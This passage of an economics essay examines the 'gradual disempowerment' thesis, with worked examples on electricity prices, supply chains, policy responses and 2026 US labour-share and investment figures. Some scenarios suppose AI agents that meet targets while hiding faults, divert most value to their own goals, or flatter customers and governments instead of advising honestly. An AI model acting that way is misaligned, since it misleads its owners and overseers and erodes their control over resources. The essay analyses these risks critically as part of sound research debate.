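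They call the bad outcome a "hollow economy". Measured output rises rapidly as agents meet their targets, while hidden faults build up in code, finance and infrastructure. People may be rich on paper but short of things that work. The retired engineer who approves summaries he barely reads could live in such an economy for years before finding out.

The equations show how this could happen, but nobody has estimated a or v for a real economy, so we don't know how likely it is. Shareholders today know little about what their companies do, yet auditors, courts and the threat of a takeover help keep companies mostly serving them. Catalini and colleagues themselves think investment in verification could keep the losses small.

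They also leave open whether the diverted resources are a loss. Their measure of welfare includes a weight for the agents' own use of resources, which is zero if the agents are considered parasites and one if they are considered humanity's successors. Matthew Barnett raised a similar question in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, noting that people don't generally regard the aristocracy's decline as bad. But whether decoupling would be bad doesn't affect whether it would happen.

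### How much depends on misaligned AI

Most of the ways all human owners could lose out involve some degree of misalignment. In the hollow economy model, the loss disappears if a equals 1, however little people can check. Salaries for AI systems make sense only if the systems have goals their owners don't share, and an aligned agent that came to hold capital would use it as people wished. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that all human owners losing out with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

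*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the opposite view. It treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if each AI system is aligned with its user and developer, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more power. The disagreement is partly about what counts as alignment. An AI that maximises a company's profits is aligned with its instructions, but may not be aligned with what the shareholders would want if they understood the results.

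The thesis is most distinctive when AI is only mildly misaligned, so that it doesn't plot to seize power but doesn't fully serve its owners either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which anyone who wants to compete must use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. Owners accept this because refusing would leave them with even less. The notes argue that this awkward middle state is unlikely to last, since people could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment. The researchers might fail, though, if alignment gets harder as AI systems and their tasks become more complex.

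The notes also describe a case in which engineers have solved alignment, and call it more convincing than expected. Companies in this scenario could build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer to hear that their choices are wise. Governments want flattery too, and eventually the companies believe their own products. People who insisted on honest advice could protect their own wealth, but they might hold less than 1% of the total. But the scenario would require nearly all large investors to go without accurate advice about their own money, which they have strong reasons to pay for.

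## How a smaller share could become real want, and what the figures show

Relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if something makes necessities harder to get. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. AI systems and the firms that run them could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains for human goods could shrink as firms switch to more profitable customers. And economic decisions could become too fast and complicated for people to follow or regulate.

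### Bidding for the same electricity

Suppose a greenhouse and a data centre buy power from the same grid. In this invented example, a kilogram of tomatoes takes 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity at 10 cents each, plus $3 of other costs, mostly wages, for a total of $4. Robots then cut the other costs to $1, while demand from data centres pushes up the price of power.

If e is the electricity needed per kilogram, P the price of power and c the other costs, a kilogram costs

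eP + c.

| Case | Other costs | Electricity per kg | Price of power | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3 | 10 kWh | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Robots, power price doubles | $1 | 10 kWh | $0.20 | $3.00 |
| Robots, power price rises fivefold | $1 | 10 kWh | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Robots and a more efficient greenhouse | $1 | 5 kWh | $0.50 | $3.50 |

With robots, tomatoes stay cheaper than before until the price of power reaches 30 cents. Even if the other costs fell to zero, power above 40 cents would make tomatoes more expensive than before, unless growers also used less of it.

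How high the price of electricity goes depends on what other buyers can earn from it. If a data centre earns 50 cents from each kilowatt-hour after other costs, it will pay up to 50 cents. A greenhouse that uses robots can't pay more than 30 cents if its customers won't pay more than $4 a kilogram, so it closes if the price rises above that. But power will stay at 50 cents only if nobody can supply more of it for less, and investors can build more power stations. They can't create more land, which is why Korinek identifies the scarcity of things nobody can reproduce as the mechanism that endangers people.

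It also matters who collects the 50 cents. A household that owns part of the power station may gain more as an owner than it loses as a shopper. The danger is greatest for people who own nothing, and there could be many of them if ownership becomes as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect.

### When suppliers leave

The second route can raise prices without any shortage of resources. Suppose a shoe factory costs $10 million a year to keep open, and each pair costs another $10 to make. If yearly sales fall from a million pairs to 100,000, the total cost per pair rises from $20 to $110. Suppliers back along the chain have fixed costs too, so their cost per unit also rises as orders fall.

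This requires people to buy less than before, and in the purely relative version they don't. If human consumption grows by 3% a year, the shoe factory keeps its customers, however fast the rest of the economy grows. But a supplier that can sell the same output to machines for more may drop its human customers, even though they have as much to spend as before.

Losing the ability to follow economic decisions wouldn't by itself make anyone poor. Nobody understands the whole of today's economy, and most people in rich countries still eat well. But the loss would make the other two problems harder to fix. A regulator who can't tell whether food is expensive because of a real shortage, hoarding or a faulty trading program can't choose the right remedy.

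### Gains from trade

The comparative-advantage reply shows that people and machines can both gain from trade, but not how much people would gain. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), Korinek pointed out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee terms of trade good enough for people to make a living.

Suppose electricity is the only scarce resource. An AI system needs g units of it to do a year of a person's work, and producing what that person needs to live for the year takes s units. At a power price of P, running the AI system costs gP, and no employer will pay her more than that. Her cost of living is sP, so she can live on her wages only if g is at least as large as s.

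The price of power doesn't change the share of her needs that her wages can cover, because more expensive power raises her cost of living and the cost of the competing machine in the same proportion. If s is 10,000 kWh and g is 1,000, her wages cover at most a tenth of her needs, whatever power costs. Trade continues because she is better off with a tenth than with nothing, and an employer may still save a little by hiring her. Better software keeps lowering g. Better farming and building also lower s, but only so far, because people need food and warmth.

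The ceiling doesn't apply to jobs where customers insist on a human worker. Those jobs could pay well as long as the customers had money, so the jobs would mostly depend on spending by people who owned capital.

Korinek expects poorer countries to be more exposed because they depend on selling cheap labour. If AI replaced that labour, they would trade with rich countries on worse terms, and compensating their workers would be very difficult.

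Losing the option to work also makes other losses more dangerous. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of Kulveit's co-authors observed that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might.

### Income, reserves and steering

The simplest of the three policies Korinek proposes is a regular income that covers subsistence, and he notes that technology may reduce the amount people need. But a fixed sum gives people little protection when others bid up prices. In the greenhouse example, $4 buys a kilogram of tomatoes before AI, but only two-thirds of a kilogram once the price reaches $6 per kilogram. The payment would have to rise with the price of whatever was scarce.

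He next proposes reserving some resources for people by restricting property rights. The state could set aside land or power that machines may not own, so the greenhouse would keep its electricity however much the data centre offered for it. That electricity would then be unavailable for computing. If people could rent their reserved share to data centres, they would have an income that, unlike a fixed payment, rose with the price of power, but they would then need somewhere to buy food.

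Korinek also suggests steering technological progress. One example would be research into greenhouses that use half the electricity. The last line of the table shows how much such greenhouses could help.

A very rich economy could probably afford any of these policies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that keeping everyone now alive would be very cheap, and that even a limit of eight children per person would be enough for a while. Another comment on the essay notes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population, but adds that those governments needed their people's work.

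### Would people notice in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could deal with the problem as it appeared. An AI takeover or a coup might be impossible to stop by the time it became obvious, but a slow decline would give people time to understand its causes and design remedies with AI's help. If everyone were heading for real want, they would also have a very strong reason to prevent it. The essay therefore suggests putting off most of the work on the problem.

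*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the gradual scenarios pay too little attention to resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues mention open conflict only briefly, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, and they treat the public largely as onlookers. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in creative industries have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, so disempowerment in one would not necessarily extend to the rest.

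His examples are good evidence that people resist, but weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes in creative industries can succeed because studios still need writers, but a fully automated firm would not need them. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, before most people have suffered much. This is a serious problem for the plan to wait, because people may lose much of their power to act before they see the evidence that would persuade them to.

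Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic power also shapes politics and opinion, so the people who need to respond may lose the means or the will to do so. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of them wrote that he worried most about a culture in which people have been persuaded that handing power to AI quickly is good. He also doubted that powerful people would cooperate easily, since there is often no obvious way to divide the gains.

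The essay's author asked why the economy, politics and culture wouldn't reinforce one another in staying good, given that they start out fairly good. I think this is the right question, and the thesis has an answer only if the value of human work falls far enough to overcome that reinforcement. Voters who still control taxation when wages fall could stop the decline early. Neither side has much evidence for predicting whether they would.

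### Korinek's signs in the American figures

In 2018 Korinek listed developments that would fit a shift of resources towards machines, and suggested that the shift might already have begun. The inputs machines need most would become more expensive, but the whole basket of things machines absorb would become cheaper relative to the basket people buy. Labour's share of income would fall, and resources would accumulate in the technology sector. An ordinary investment boom could also produce most of these signs.

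Korinek gave programmers and land in Silicon Valley as examples of inputs getting more expensive. The clearest example in 2026 is memory chips. Demand from AI data centres has made them scarce, so makers of phones and computers have to compete with the data centres for them.

This resembles the greenhouse example, with memory in place of electricity. But manufacturers can build more memory factories, and any sudden jump in demand would cause a shortage until they did. The shortage would be better evidence of decoupling if it lasted long after they had time to expand. Expensive memory chips fit Korinek's first sign, but memory is only one of the things machines absorb, so its price doesn't show whether the whole basket is getting cheaper relative to what people buy.

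### The falling labour share

Labour's share in the nonfarm business sector fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, as Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the second-quarter share at 52.9%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*. The bureau's latest figure is 52.8%, published in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

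A broader measure has also reached a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they make up less than half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) describes this as a share of GDP. The difference is small, because gross domestic income measures the same economy by adding up incomes instead of spending. Neither number is directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which comes from a series with a different definition.

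Most of the decline came before AI could do much work. The business-sector share fell by about ten percentage points between early 2000 and early 2026, or roughly a tenth of a point per quarter. It then fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter. That is much faster, but a one-quarter drop may be temporary, and AI may not be the cause.

Even if AI had caused labour's share to fall, that wouldn't establish decoupling. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows profits up by $206 billion in the third quarter, after a rise of $384 billion in the second. People largely own the firms that earned those profits. The figures support the premise that labour can lose ground while the economy grows, but they don't show production turning away from human wants.

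### Investment and consumption

Businesses are putting more resources into technology. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and investment in software at 9.6%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Business investment as a whole grew at 12.7%. These growth rates don't measure AI's share of investment, and the equipment category includes ordinary computers as well as AI servers.

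Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres squeezed out home building, which would be an early case of machines outbidding people. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing for data centres pushed up interest rates or builders moved to better-paid work, but the investment totals can't show whether either happened.

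Consumer spending gives the thesis less support. It grew at 3.8% in the first official estimate for the quarter, while GDP grew at 3.4%. Including price rises, consumer spending grew at about 6% and GDP at 5.6%, so the consumption share of GDP rose slightly. The second estimate raised GDP growth to 4.3%, partly by revising consumer spending upwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, reports that real consumer spending stalled in September, but one month doesn't establish a trend.

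Consumption's share of GDP can miss part of a shift toward investment, because America imports many of its chips. Statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying it doesn't reduce consumption's share of GDP. Measuring consumption as a share of consumer spending plus private fixed investment avoids this problem. In the first estimate, that total grew at 4.9%, faster than consumer spending alone, so consumption's share of it fell, though at a pace of at most about one percentage point a year.

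That is far from the invented example in which output grew by 20% a year and human consumption by 3%. It is also what an ordinary investment boom looks like. Later figures could distinguish such a boom from decoupling. If the new data centres don't eventually sell enough to people, or to firms that serve people, investment would fall back in an ordinary boom but keep growing under decoupling.

### Purchases by AI agents

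Spending delegated to AI agents bears more directly on the thesis than chip prices do, but a count of agents' purchases would be hard to interpret. When an agent orders someone's dinner, the agent makes the choice, though a restaurant still cooks a meal for a person to eat. Purchases would be evidence of decoupling only if they drifted from users' wishes or served the agents' own goals.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls a market in which AI agents trade permeable if money and goods pass easily between it and the human economy, and impermeable if they don't. Tomašev and his colleagues expect present trends to produce a large and highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed.

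Permeability has mixed implications for decoupling. As long as agents earn their money from human customers, a change in what people want will affect the agents' markets too. But the same openness lets agents bid against the greenhouse for electricity, which can raise the price of food. An impermeable market, where agents traded only in credits that bought nothing outside it, couldn't have that effect.
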